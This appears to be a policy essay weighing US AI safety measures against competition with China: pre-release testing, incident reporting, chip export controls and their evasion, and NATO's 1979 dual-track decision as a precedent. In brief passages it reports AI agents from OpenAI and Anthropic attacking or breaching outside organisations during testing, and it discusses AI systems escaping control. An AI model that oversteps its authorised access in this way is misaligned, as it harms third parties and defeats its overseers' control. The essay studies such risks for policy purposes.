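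Testing before release lets officials learn what a model can do before criminals find out. If China is a rival, testing the best American model also gives Washington some idea of what Chinese models will be able to do several months later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for this testing. Fist and colleagues recommend giving it a budget of at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184, some of whom would work inside the companies. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers expected four American technology companies to invest $320 billion in AI in 2025, and CAISI's recommended budget is about 0.03 percent of that. The budget is therefore a minor issue compared with any delay while companies wait for results.

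AI testing in the United States relies heavily on goodwill. Egan and colleagues, at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, warn that voluntary information-sharing between laboratories and government already has problems. They expect it to fall short as openness becomes more expensive for companies, and want the White House to plan for compulsory testing in case that happens. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

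The 2026 accidents also show a limit of testing before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models breached outside organisations in the same way. Testing a model just before its public release is too late for these dangers, and a badly isolated test creates new ones. Officials would also need to know how companies use their models internally.

Mandatory incident reporting could fill part of that gap. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to tell the government about critical safety incidents, including those involving internal use. It would also require them to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would cover models used only inside the company, and the AI Whistleblower Protection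 Act of 2025 would protect employees who report concerns. Fist and colleagues support reporting requirements like these but oppose any law that would force companies to publish their scientific methods. New York's own frontier model law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News reports.

Incident reports would help Washington spot patterns that no single company could see. If China is acting as a rival, such a pattern might be sabotage disguised as a series of malfunctions. American officials would also have accurate information to share through the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on if China is sincere. The drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk that an enemy could learn a company's weaknesses from a leaked report, which is a good reason to keep the details confidential. However, a company can report only what it notices. Hugging Face disclosed the July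 attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Research on controlling AI systems covers training them to do what their makers intend, monitoring them and stopping them if they misbehave. Fist and colleagues suggest that the government pay for some of the computing time that laboratories' safety teams need. They also want CAISI to write guidelines on when automated AI research becomes too risky and how companies should then move people and chips from the most dangerous work to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They think specialists have not yet agreed on a strategy for managing rapid AI progress.

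Safety research is useful whether the US competes or cooperates with China, because a system that ignores its instructions is little use in either case. How much the research slows AI development depends on its scale. A government grant hardly slows anyone, but a rule that reserved a third of a laboratory's chips for safety research might slow that laboratory a great deal.

Whether to publish the results is a separate decision that depends on China's intentions. A China that sincerely wanted to reduce risk would use American methods to avoid accidents, which would make both countries safer. A rival would avoid accidents too, but it would also gain an AI system it could rely on to repress or coerce people. Washington can fund the research now and decide later what to share, perhaps method by method.

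### Can resilience win a race?

In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, RAND researchers Mazarr and Agachi (2025) try to fit measures like these into a national strategy. They set out six archetypal strategies and end with several no-regret steps that could be the foundations of a full strategy. They think Washington has paid too little attention to developing one, and that most plans concentrate on the technology and so don't fully address the upheaval it will bring. Treating the steps as foundations is sensible because officials can start on them while still arguing about the rest.

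The "AGI Rideout" strategy by Frelinger and Mueller borrows from the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. A country whose missiles could survive an attack had less reason to fire first in a crisis. An AI industry that could survive sabotage or a sudden Chinese breakthrough might give American leaders similar patience. They also want to keep as many options open as possible for a world with advanced AI, without disrupting American progress toward it. The part of their plan that strengthens the AI industry probably passes the no-regret test, but the military part may not, because it could alarm China even if it is sincere.

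Jackson goes further, arguing that resilience is itself a competitive advantage. He describes a "pentathlon" of AI races, in which countries compete to develop the technology, adopt it across their economies, use it militarily and dominate the global market, while trying to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. In his account, reaching advanced AI first is only a sprint. It is followed by a marathon in which each country accumulates benefits from AI and losses from accidents year after year, and the country with the largest net benefit wins.

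He imagines four futures, from one in which AI accidents are like occasional small fires to a "firestorm" in which the damage far exceeds the benefits. In the two middle futures, costs and benefits are nearly equal. The country that came second eventually overtakes the winner if it keeps its costs just 5 percent lower.

Jackson's graphs are notional, but made-up numbers can illustrate the idea. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the runner-up starts two years late but loses 5% less to accidents. If the winner loses 90 a year to accidents, it nets 10 while the runner-up nets 14.5, so the runner-up catches up in total net benefits about six and a half years after the winner started. If the winner loses 103 a year, it ends each year down 3 while the runner-up gains a little over 2. If the winner loses only 20 a year, it nets 80 and the runner-up 81, so the runner-up doesn't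 catch up until 162 years after the winner started.

Resilience therefore wins a long competition only if AI accidents destroy a large part of what AI produces, and Jackson expects resilience to matter less in the milder futures. Jackson also assumes that the competition will be long. If the first country to build superintelligence could disarm everyone else, being 5 percent better at managing accidents would help the other countries little. But his argument supports no-regret measures even if the United States comes first, because the winner also keeps more if it has fewer accidents. In the worse futures the damage also spreads across borders, so American hospitals would need protection from a Chinese system that escaped control even if Beijing had sincerely tried to prevent the escape.

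### Would safety rules cost the United States its lead?

American officials who fear falling behind China object that such rules would slow the United States down. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Senator Ted Cruz argued that the United States should beat China by innovating faster, without burdening developers with European-style rules. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said President Biden had hamstrung American companies with his executive order on AI without asking whether China would do the same to its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law.

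Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, a law professor who teaches in China, argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
3. Arriving first adds more to national security than hasty deployment takes away.

He argues against a lasting lead by citing a ranking based on users' votes, where the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Knowledge spreads through open models, leaks and researchers who change jobs. These percentages may exaggerate how far China has caught up, since scores can bunch together while one country still reaches each new level months earlier. Fist and colleagues put the American lead at about eight months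 and think stricter controls on technology could extend it to more than two years.

A short lead also helps the other side of the argument. If the United States is only eight months ahead, a dangerous shortcut buys very little, as Abiri says, but a rule that takes six months to satisfy would use up most of the lead. Whether safety rules pass the no-regret test against a rival China therefore depends mainly on how much delay they cause. Abiri has gathered some measurements:

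| Case | Measured effect | Why it is an imperfect guide |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot, under China's 2023 rules | Launch delayed by about six months | The rules also enforce political censorship |
| Most leading Chinese models, once paperwork was standardised | Cleared within weeks | Same rules, and little is public about how thorough the checks are |
| British scheme for testing new financial products | Approval 40 percent faster than usual | Companies chose to apply |
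| American drug reviews after reforms from 1992 onwards | Median time fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months | Still longer than the American lead in AI |
| IBM's standards for tracking data | Data clearance 58 to 62 percent faster | The company's own figures, and not about safety tests |

None of these cases measures how much a frontier safety rule would burden an American laboratory. Abiri uses them to argue that good rules can speed companies up, and some of them show regulators working faster, but a faster review can still be slower than no review. The cases show more convincingly how much the design of a review matters. The Chinese process held up one early chatbot for half a year and later took weeks. American drug reviews became faster when the regulator had fixed deadlines, clear standards of evidence and enough resources. Compulsory AI testing by an understaffed office would be the worst arrangement,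 because companies would wait for results and learn little from them.

China's rules apply to products for the public, so Baidu could keep developing its next model while it waited for approval. An American test before release would likewise delay sales more than research. It would still set the US back somewhat in a race, since sales help pay for chips, but much less than requiring permission before each training run.

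China has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023, which partly answers Sacks's question about whether it would do the same. American companies would not be the only ones with compliance requirements. But Beijing also dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules, and Reuters linked the softer version to Beijing's wish to support the industry. Chinese officials also seem to worry about falling behind.

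On the remaining assumption, about security, Abiri argues that a country that abandons safety checks to get ahead will soon face the same dangerous capabilities in its adversaries' hands, with fewer defences. Egan and colleagues add that a serious accident could turn the public against AI, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades. Fist and colleagues worry about a similar backlash, such as broad bans on new data centres. The harm from such a backlash would far outweigh the benefit of saving a few weeks on testing.

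The officials are right that even a short delay could be disastrous in one situation, where the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the rest and a hostile China is only weeks behind. Abiri's evidence about how quickly past capabilities spread can't rule that situation out. But this possibility is an argument only against slow rules, and most of the six measures are not slow.

### Which measures pass?

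| Measure | Result | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Passes | Rules so broad that they block ordinary research |
| Defence of infrastructure | Passes | Attackers getting the tools before defenders |
| Protection of model weights | Passes | Secrecy so strict that research slows badly |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Passes | Leaks, or so many trivial reports that officials miss serious ones |
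| Control research | Passes if government pays for extra work | Taking a large share of chips from a laboratory in a close race |
| Testing before release | Passes only if it is quick | Waits of several months, or tests that are not properly isolated |

Four measures pass outright because they barely affect the speed of AI development, so their results don't depend on how dangerous it would be to lose a month. People can also support them without believing that AI will soon become superintelligent, since stolen models, software flaws and pandemics are already problems.

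Control research and testing need a limit on how much they slow American companies down. For testing, Congress could give CAISI a fixed period by law, perhaps 30 days, after which a company could release its model unless the testers had found a specific danger. This deadline would protect the American lead if China is a rival, and it would do little harm if China is sincere, as long as CAISI had enough people to finish the tests in time.

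## Can chip export controls and talks with Beijing work together?

Unlike a stockpile of respirators, chip export controls target China and draw a reaction from Beijing. US officials therefore have to consider how much the controls slow China down, how China responds, and whether they undermine the concurrent US talks with Beijing on AI risk.

### What the controls cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Sellers need a BIS licence to send advanced AI chips, or the most advanced chipmaking tools, to China. The chip controls also cover companies based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that this applies to subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License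 Requirements* (2026). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the licence requirement by ordering through a Singapore subsidiary.

BIS began in October 2022 with controls meant to hold back China's advanced weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). They did not cover older kinds of chip. A year later, BIS extended the controls to less powerful chips, more equipment and more countries, according to Mondaq (2023). In December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and new limits on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI processors with data. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the strategy was to "constrain China's ability to indigenize advanced technologies", or make them at home, according to RCR Wireless'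 *US further limits China's chip advancements* (2024).

The Trump administration then loosened the controls for some chips, including the H200. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that licences for certain chips going to China would be refused and introduced case-by-case review. The conditions, printed in the Federal Register (2026), are fairly strict. An independent American laboratory has to test every shipment, the buyer has to screen its own customers, and total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The ceiling on H200s therefore stops rising once American customers move on to newer chips.

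Few of these sales seem to have happened by the summer. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's revenue forecast for the following quarter assumed no data-centre sales to China. That might reflect Washington's conditions, Beijing's reluctance to depend on American chips, or cautious accounting, and each would have different policy implications.

### Smuggling, renting and copying

A Chinese company that can't buy the best chips can have them smuggled in through another country. Smuggling is hidden, so estimates of how many chips are involved are bound to be rough. Until recently, the company could get the same computing power more simply by renting chips in a data centre abroad, which was apparently legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) asks why anyone would bother to smuggle chips when they had that option.

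Renting computing power was already common among Chinese companies by January 2025. That month Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Chinese companies accounted for much of this, though by no means all.

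A developer can get around the controls without obtaining restricted chips by using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This saves computing power and time because the developer doesn't have to repeat all the experiments that made the stronger model good. The stronger model's owner can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts, but the developer can spread its questions over many accounts and use intermediaries.

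A company that copies a model through distillation still needs some chips to train its own model and many more to serve millions of customers. If Chinese companies copied American models easily, export controls would do less to keep dangerous abilities out of China, but they would still limit how widely the Chinese economy and army could use those abilities. Officials should therefore expect chip controls to help less against a new bioweapon than against large-scale military planning with AI.

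### The rule of November 2026

BIS's interim rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The bureau dated its announcement 15 November and posted the text the next day. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calls it the largest expansion of these controls under Trump.

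The rule's timing suggests it may have been a message to Xi, but there were also domestic reasons for it. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the rule followed closer scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia.

| Way round the controls | What BIS now requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
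| Renting chips abroad | A licence to supply a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from China or other embargoed countries | Smaller amounts, and data centres inside the United States |
| Smuggling through third countries | A licence for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Shipments to some American-owned recipients, with monthly reports |
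| Having Chinese-designed chips made abroad | A licence that depends on who designed the chip | Factories in China, which Washington can't easily police |
| Distillation | Very little | Most of it |

The set amount is 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP). To work out a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A data centre therefore passes 12 million when it provides Chinese and other restricted companies with 758 H200s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

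A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 758 of the chips need roughly one megawatt before cooling. Malaysia's three gigawatts would be about 3,000 times that. The threshold is low enough to catch any large foreign cluster that serves Chinese customers, and operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between connected sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together. Small, unlinked clusters would be poorly suited to training one huge model, but operators could still use them to answer customers' questions.

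Sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre won't disclose this, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule can also cover chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign operator needs permission if it later starts using them to serve restricted companies above the threshold. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

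The rule restricts distillation only in limited cases. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that it covers computing a data centre provides to a third party if that party supplies AI models to Chinese companies. It does not cover a Chinese company that queries an American model running in Virginia. In the document that set out the rule, BIS also formally removed a Biden-era control on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. Washington has therefore tightened control of chips while relying more on the laboratories' own security to protect finished models.

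The legal basis for restricting remote access may also be weak. BIS earlier told companies that its regulations didn't cover selling computing as a service, and it supported a bill to extend its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS thought it needed the new law. BIS now argues that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main remote user of exported chips, and it advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Some companies will probably disagree, and a court may have to decide.

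### What the controls gain and lose

If China is an instrumental rival, chip controls can give the US more time. How much more depends on how quickly Chinese factories replace the missing chips, and the controls encourage that replacement by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese developers need 100 units of computing to match the American frontier and Chinese factories supply 20. Without export controls, developers buy the other 80 from the United States, and Chinese chip output grows by 20 percent a year. With controls, they go without those 80 units, and output grows by 40 percent a year because every Chinese buyer has to use local chips. Chinese factories supply all 100 units in just under five years with controls and just under nine without them.

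In this example, the controls hurt China for almost five years, after which Washington has no chips left to withhold. If it had kept selling, it could have kept the threat of cutting China off for another four years. The controls are the better choice if the next five years decide who leads in AI, but may be the worse one if the decisive moment comes in year seven.

Supporters of controls can dispute two of the assumptions. First, China may have been determined to make its own chips anyway. When BIS tightened the rules in December 2024, it noted that Beijing had already ordered and paid Chinese companies to work toward self-sufficiency in chips. If output would have grown by 35 percent a year without controls, China would have become self-sufficient in about five years and four months, so the controls would have sped this up by only about seven months. Second, the amount of computing needed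 at the frontier is unlikely to stay at 100. If it also grows by 40 percent a year, Chinese factories never catch up.

Withholding chips from China increases demand for Chinese ones, while withholding chipmaking tools makes those chips harder to produce. If tool controls cut annual growth in Chinese chip output from 40 percent to 25 percent, self-sufficiency takes a little over seven years instead of five. Officials who want lasting leverage should therefore care more about the tools. They could even let China buy some older chips while refusing it the machines to make its own, which is roughly what the H200 policy and the equipment controls do together.

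If Beijing sincerely wants to reduce catastrophic risk, the controls have less to protect against and could damage trust. Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times already treat American safety talk and American restrictions as one policy of containment, and a new rule in the week of a summit makes that view more believable. A Chinese official who wanted mutual limits would have to explain to colleagues why China should agree to them with a government that was already restricting it.

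The controls could still be worth having if they lengthen the American lead and the laboratories use the extra time for safety. Xi still met Trump on the day the November rule took effect, which is some evidence that tighter controls don't end the talks, although attending a meeting is easy. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether he would have offered something substantial if BIS had waited a month.

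### Should Washington bargain with the controls?

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, would keep the best chips out of any bargain. Welcoming the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said they were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". A fixed policy has advantages. If the controls protect Americans from Chinese weapons, trading them for a promise about AI safety would give up one kind of security for another that may be less certain. Beijing would also learn that it could get a restriction lifted by being difficult in other areas.

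Beijing may have already learned that US export controls are negotiable. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted ones, because Chinese companies could otherwise use subsidiaries to get round the list. Six weeks later, after trade negotiations with China, BIS suspended this "Affiliates Rule" until 10 November 2026. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) notes that the individual listings stayed in force, so the concession was limited. But Washington can't easily tell Beijing that security controls are never negotiable a year after relaxing one following trade talks. If Washington will adjust controls for the sake of trade, it should at least consider whether a reduction in catastrophic risk would justify doing the same.

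The opposite policy would be to relax some controls in return for restraint that the United States could verify. China probably has an interest in such a deal, since one of Chan's suggestions was that Xi wanted to limit American efforts to hold Chinese AI back. But the United States can't take back chips once they are delivered. Suppose it lets China buy 100,000 H200s in exchange for a limit on training, and discovers three months later that China never kept to the limit. China keeps all 100,000 chips if Nvidia delivered them at once, but only 30,000 if Nvidia delivers 10,000 a month. If Chinese companies only rent the chips, they keep none, although they do keep any model they have trained in the meantime.

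Renting computing power to Chinese companies would therefore be a safer first concession than selling them chips. BIS could still allow it, since the new rule doesn't apply to data centres in the United States and licences for foreign ones are reviewed case by case. Moolenaar would presumably object that a Chinese model trained in Texas is as dangerous as one trained in Malaysia. Beijing might not want the offer either, because its leading companies would depend on machines that Washington could watch or switch off, and its chip programme is meant to end that dependence.

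Others want controls because they expect pressure to make China more willing to deal. Aschenbrenner would offer Beijing terms once the United States was clearly going to win, and Amodei has called for chip restrictions and cooperation with China at the same time. This is reasonable, since a government that expects to catch up has less reason to accept limits than one that expects to fall further behind. But the pressure works only if Beijing believes an agreement would ease the controls. If Chinese leaders think the controls will stay whatever they do, their best response is to build more chip factories.

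People who want chip export controls as leverage and people who want them to be permanent can support the same rule for incompatible reasons. They will notice the disagreement when China first offers something in return for loosening the controls. Until then, each group's statements weaken the other's case in Beijing, because Chinese officials can't tell which group's view is American policy.

AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* relies less on leverage. It recommends competing with China and talking to it at the same time, arguing that China will eventually develop advanced AI even if it stays behind. A Chinese model a year behind the American frontier could still help a terrorist or escape human control, and export controls would only have delayed the problem. The essay also suggests that Trump's taste for bilateral deals may create openings that a more conventional president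 would miss. It makes a good case for holding talks under any chip policy, but leaves open whether chips should be part of the deal.

### What the talks could give away

Safety talks can also weaken the controls directly if American experts pass on methods that make up for a shortage of chips. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses how the two countries could work together without spreading technology in this way. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also help a developer train a model to do so. Research into how models work internally, which is meant to show whether a system is safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs make AI cheaper to build without making it safer, which helps developers who are short of chips most of all.

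American negotiators have to consider what each exchange would let China do. Telling China that an AI agent escaped from a test, and what damage it did, reveals little about how to build a better agent, but sharing the full set of test problems might reveal a lot. Withholding the problems makes both countries a little less safe if China is sincere about reducing catastrophic risk, while sharing them could undo some of what export controls achieve if China is a rival. Washington can start sharing incident reports right away and leave the harder cases until it has seen how Beijing handles those reports.

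### When the combination is a hedge

Controls and talks can work together as a hedge only if Beijing can believe that the controls don't rule out an agreement. That depends partly on what American officials say the controls are for.

US officials have described the aim of the chip controls in different ways. BIS spoke in 2022 of weapons and repression, Raimondo of stopping China from making its own advanced technology, and Moolenaar of protecting "America's lead in the AI race". A China that is serious about catastrophic risk could accept restrictions on military use, much as other rivals do, but it would find it harder to agree to mutual limits with a government whose declared aim was to keep it behind permanently. An exemption in the November rule suggests a narrower aim. BIS exempted computing that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest videos or products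 to customers, as long as someone files a report on it. BIS would have had little reason to make that exception if it wanted to damage every part of Chinese AI.

Beijing would also need to know what might get a restriction eased. Case-by-case review allows BIS to approve requests, but a Chinese company or ministry can't plan around a decision it can't predict. Washington could publish a few conditions. For example, it might allow a Chinese laboratory to rent more computing power if the laboratory accepted outside testing of the models it trained, and withdraw the permission if the laboratory turned the testers away. BIS's claim, three years later, that its 2023 rule had covered remote use all along makes such an offer less believable. Chinese negotiators may worry that BIS will announce more prohibitions under existing rules after they have signed an agreement.

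The talks also need some protection from disputes over chips. The Treasury Department now works on both. It prepared Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, when Hass and Chan expected AI cooperation against non-state actors to be on the agenda. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council also wrote the November rule, an unusual statement that WilmerHale reads as a sign that agencies were divided over whether to issue the rule at all. Having one department in charge of both the talks and chip controls could keep them consistent. It could also tempt negotiators to give up a security control for a better trade deal, or lead Beijing to respond to a chip rule by cancelling a meeting on AI accidents.

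A separate channel for technical officials would reduce that danger, but those officials would need the authority to use it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) argues that even when leaders want to cooperate, little happens unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds, weigh economic interests against security and approve the next step. It describes this as a particular problem in Washington, where senior officials change with each administration. The two governments could agree now not to suspend incident reports in protest at trade or chip measures, and name the offices that will keep sending them.

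## What does NATO's 1979 dual-track decision show about arming and negotiating at once?

In the dual-track decision of December 1979, the United States and its NATO allies agreed to prepare new nuclear missiles for Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. Eight years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their missiles of this kind. NATO's governments did not know in 1979 whether Soviet leaders would ever accept a deal, so the decision is a useful precedent for hedging against an opponent whose intentions are uncertain.

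### The missiles and the offer

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older medium-range missiles with the SS-20. The old missiles took a long time to fuel, were hard to hide and carried one warhead each, while the SS-20 was mobile and accurate and carried three. Its range was 5,000 kilometres, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, so it could hit western Europe but no part of the United States except Alaska. Some Europeans doubted that an American president would risk New York to defend Hamburg. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) reports that Washington thought its existing weapons were enough to deter an attack but, to calm its allies, went along with NATO's plan.

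On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers agreed to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with one warhead. Their communiqué (NATO, 1979) also committed the alliance to withdrawing 1,000 American warheads from Europe and fitting the 572 new ones within the reduced total. The ministers backed an American offer of talks aimed at equal, verifiable limits. They committed to the missiles before any talks began because they thought NATO needed them for its defence and wanted a foundation for serious negotiations.

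### Why it was a hedge

A government that arms and negotiates at the same time is not hedging if it would never honour its offer. NATO's plan gave Moscow a deadline and, eventually, a clear way to stop the missile deployment, and it left NATO in an acceptable position if Moscow refused.

The missiles would not start arriving until December 1983, so Soviet leaders had four years to make a deal. The ministers' communiqué omits this date, but historians treat it as part of the plan. The editors' summary in German History in Documents and Images' *NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (1979) describes a decision to rearm from 1983 unless the Soviet Union had stopped deploying SS-20s by then.

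NATO was vague at first about what the Soviet Union would have to do to get the missiles cancelled. The ministers promised only to examine NATO's needs "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations". President Ronald Reagan set specific terms in November 1981 with his *zero option*, under which the United States would cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Critics suspected that some of his advisers liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse it, but Soviet leaders now knew exactly what the United States wanted in return.

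If the talks failed, NATO would have the missiles it thought it needed. A Soviet government that only wanted to delay the missiles would gain little by talking, because NATO kept preparing to deploy them during the negotiations.

The ministers presented the decision as an application of the 1967 Harmel Report. In that report NATO's members agreed to keep up their defences while seeking better relations with the Soviet bloc, and described the two aims as complementary. But the Harmel Report set out only a general policy towards the Soviet Union, with no deadline and no threat that NATO offered to drop in return for concessions, whereas the 1979 decision specified what NATO would do if Moscow did nothing. Sullivan's formula for China, to compete hard and manage the competition, is much closer to the Harmel Report than to the 1979 decision.

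### From refusal to treaty

Moscow at first refused to talk unless NATO revoked its decision, then dropped that condition in July 1980. Formal talks opened in November 1981. The Soviets proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft for each side. They wanted to count British and French weapons towards the Western total and opposed any new American missiles in Europe.

In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a private compromise during a "walk in the woods" near Geneva. Each side would have had 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would have given up the Pershing II but kept some cruise missiles. The Pentagon opposed the plan and Moscow rejected it, so it never reached the formal talks, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

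Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of people marched against the missiles in the European countries due to host them. Bohlen and colleagues write that most analysts thought Moscow was waiting for these protests to stop the deployment. The West German parliament approved the missiles anyway on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out the next day.

That autumn may also have been one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War. Soviet leaders especially feared the Pershing II because it could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. In early November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. A presidential panel of intelligence advisers concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". Nate Jones takes a similar view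 in *Able Archer 83* (2016). In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles uses Soviet-bloc archives to argue that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack. If Jones is closer to the truth, NATO's hedge was riskier than its good outcome suggests, and it succeeded partly by luck.

Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan agreed on a limit of 100 warheads each worldwide, with none in Europe. In February 1987 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles depend on the talks about long-range weapons and space defences. By July Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate shorter-range missiles too.

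The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries from having nuclear or conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They could keep similar missiles on ships and aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

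The inspections were more intrusive than any earlier nuclear agreement had allowed. Inspectors from each country counted the other's missiles at the start and watched them being destroyed. For 13 years each side could also inspect declared and former sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and ten times a year by the end, for a maximum of 185 inspections. The Americans could keep a permanent watch on the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while the Soviets watched a plant in Magna, Utah.

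### Did the missiles bring the treaty?

A simple model shows how deployment could have changed Moscow's decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union scores 5 if it keeps its SS-20s and NATO deploys nothing, 3 if neither side has such missiles (the zero option) and 1 if both do. If *r* is the probability that protests will stop the deployment, refusing the zero option is worth 5*r* + (1 − *r*) on average, which is more than 3 only when *r* is above 50 percent. Once the missiles arrive, *r* falls to roughly zero, so refusing is worth about 1 and Moscow should accept the zero option.

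This explains the refusal of 1981 to 1983 fairly well, but it also predicts a deal in 1984. No talks took place that year, and Moscow did not accept the full zero option until 1987. The old leadership may have been too ill and divided to change course, since two Soviet leaders died within 13 months. Or it may have scored a world without such missiles at less than 1, because it would have had to scrap its SS-20s while Britain and France kept their nuclear weapons. In that case, no deployment would have persuaded it, and the treaty depended on a leader with different priorities.

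Historians disagree along similar lines. Jeffrey Herf, in *War by Other Means* (1991), credits the deployment, arguing that Moscow tried and failed to split the alliance, and that this defeat discredited the old Soviet approach and made room for Gorbachev's. *NATO's Double-Track Decision*, from ENRS, a European network devoted to twentieth-century history, goes further and calls the decision the beginning of the end of the Soviet Union as a superpower. One reason it gives is that Soviet leaders could neither give up their missiles nor keep up with NATO's technology, but they did give up the missiles in 1987.

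The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen disputed the argument from strength in *Did "Peace through Strength" End the Cold War?* (1991). He put more weight on Gorbachev's new ideas about security, and pointed out that the zero option was partly due to the European peace movement. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, also gave Gorbachev most of the credit in *The Great Transition* (1994).

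The treaty's missile data support the view that Gorbachev was important. In November 1987 the Soviet Union had 387 shorter-range missiles deployed and the United States had none, yet Gorbachev agreed to scrap them all. Woodworth (2019), who helped negotiate the treaty, notes that Moscow got concessions in return, including the removal of West Germany's older Pershing missiles. Still, the American deployment can hardly explain why Gorbachev offered to include an extra class of missiles. Across both classes the treaty covered, the Soviet Union declared 1,752 missiles and the United States 859.

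But Gorbachev took the Pershing II seriously. In his memoirs he compared it to a pistol held to his country's head, and without it he would have had less reason to trade away so much. Bohlen and colleagues, all former American officials, credit both the deployment and the new leader, which seems right. The missiles gave the United States something to trade, but the trade happened only after a Soviet leader who wanted it came to power. NATO did not have to predict his arrival, because it could leave its offer open for years. The wait was tolerable, provided that the war scare of 1983 was less serious than it looked.

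### The end of the treaty

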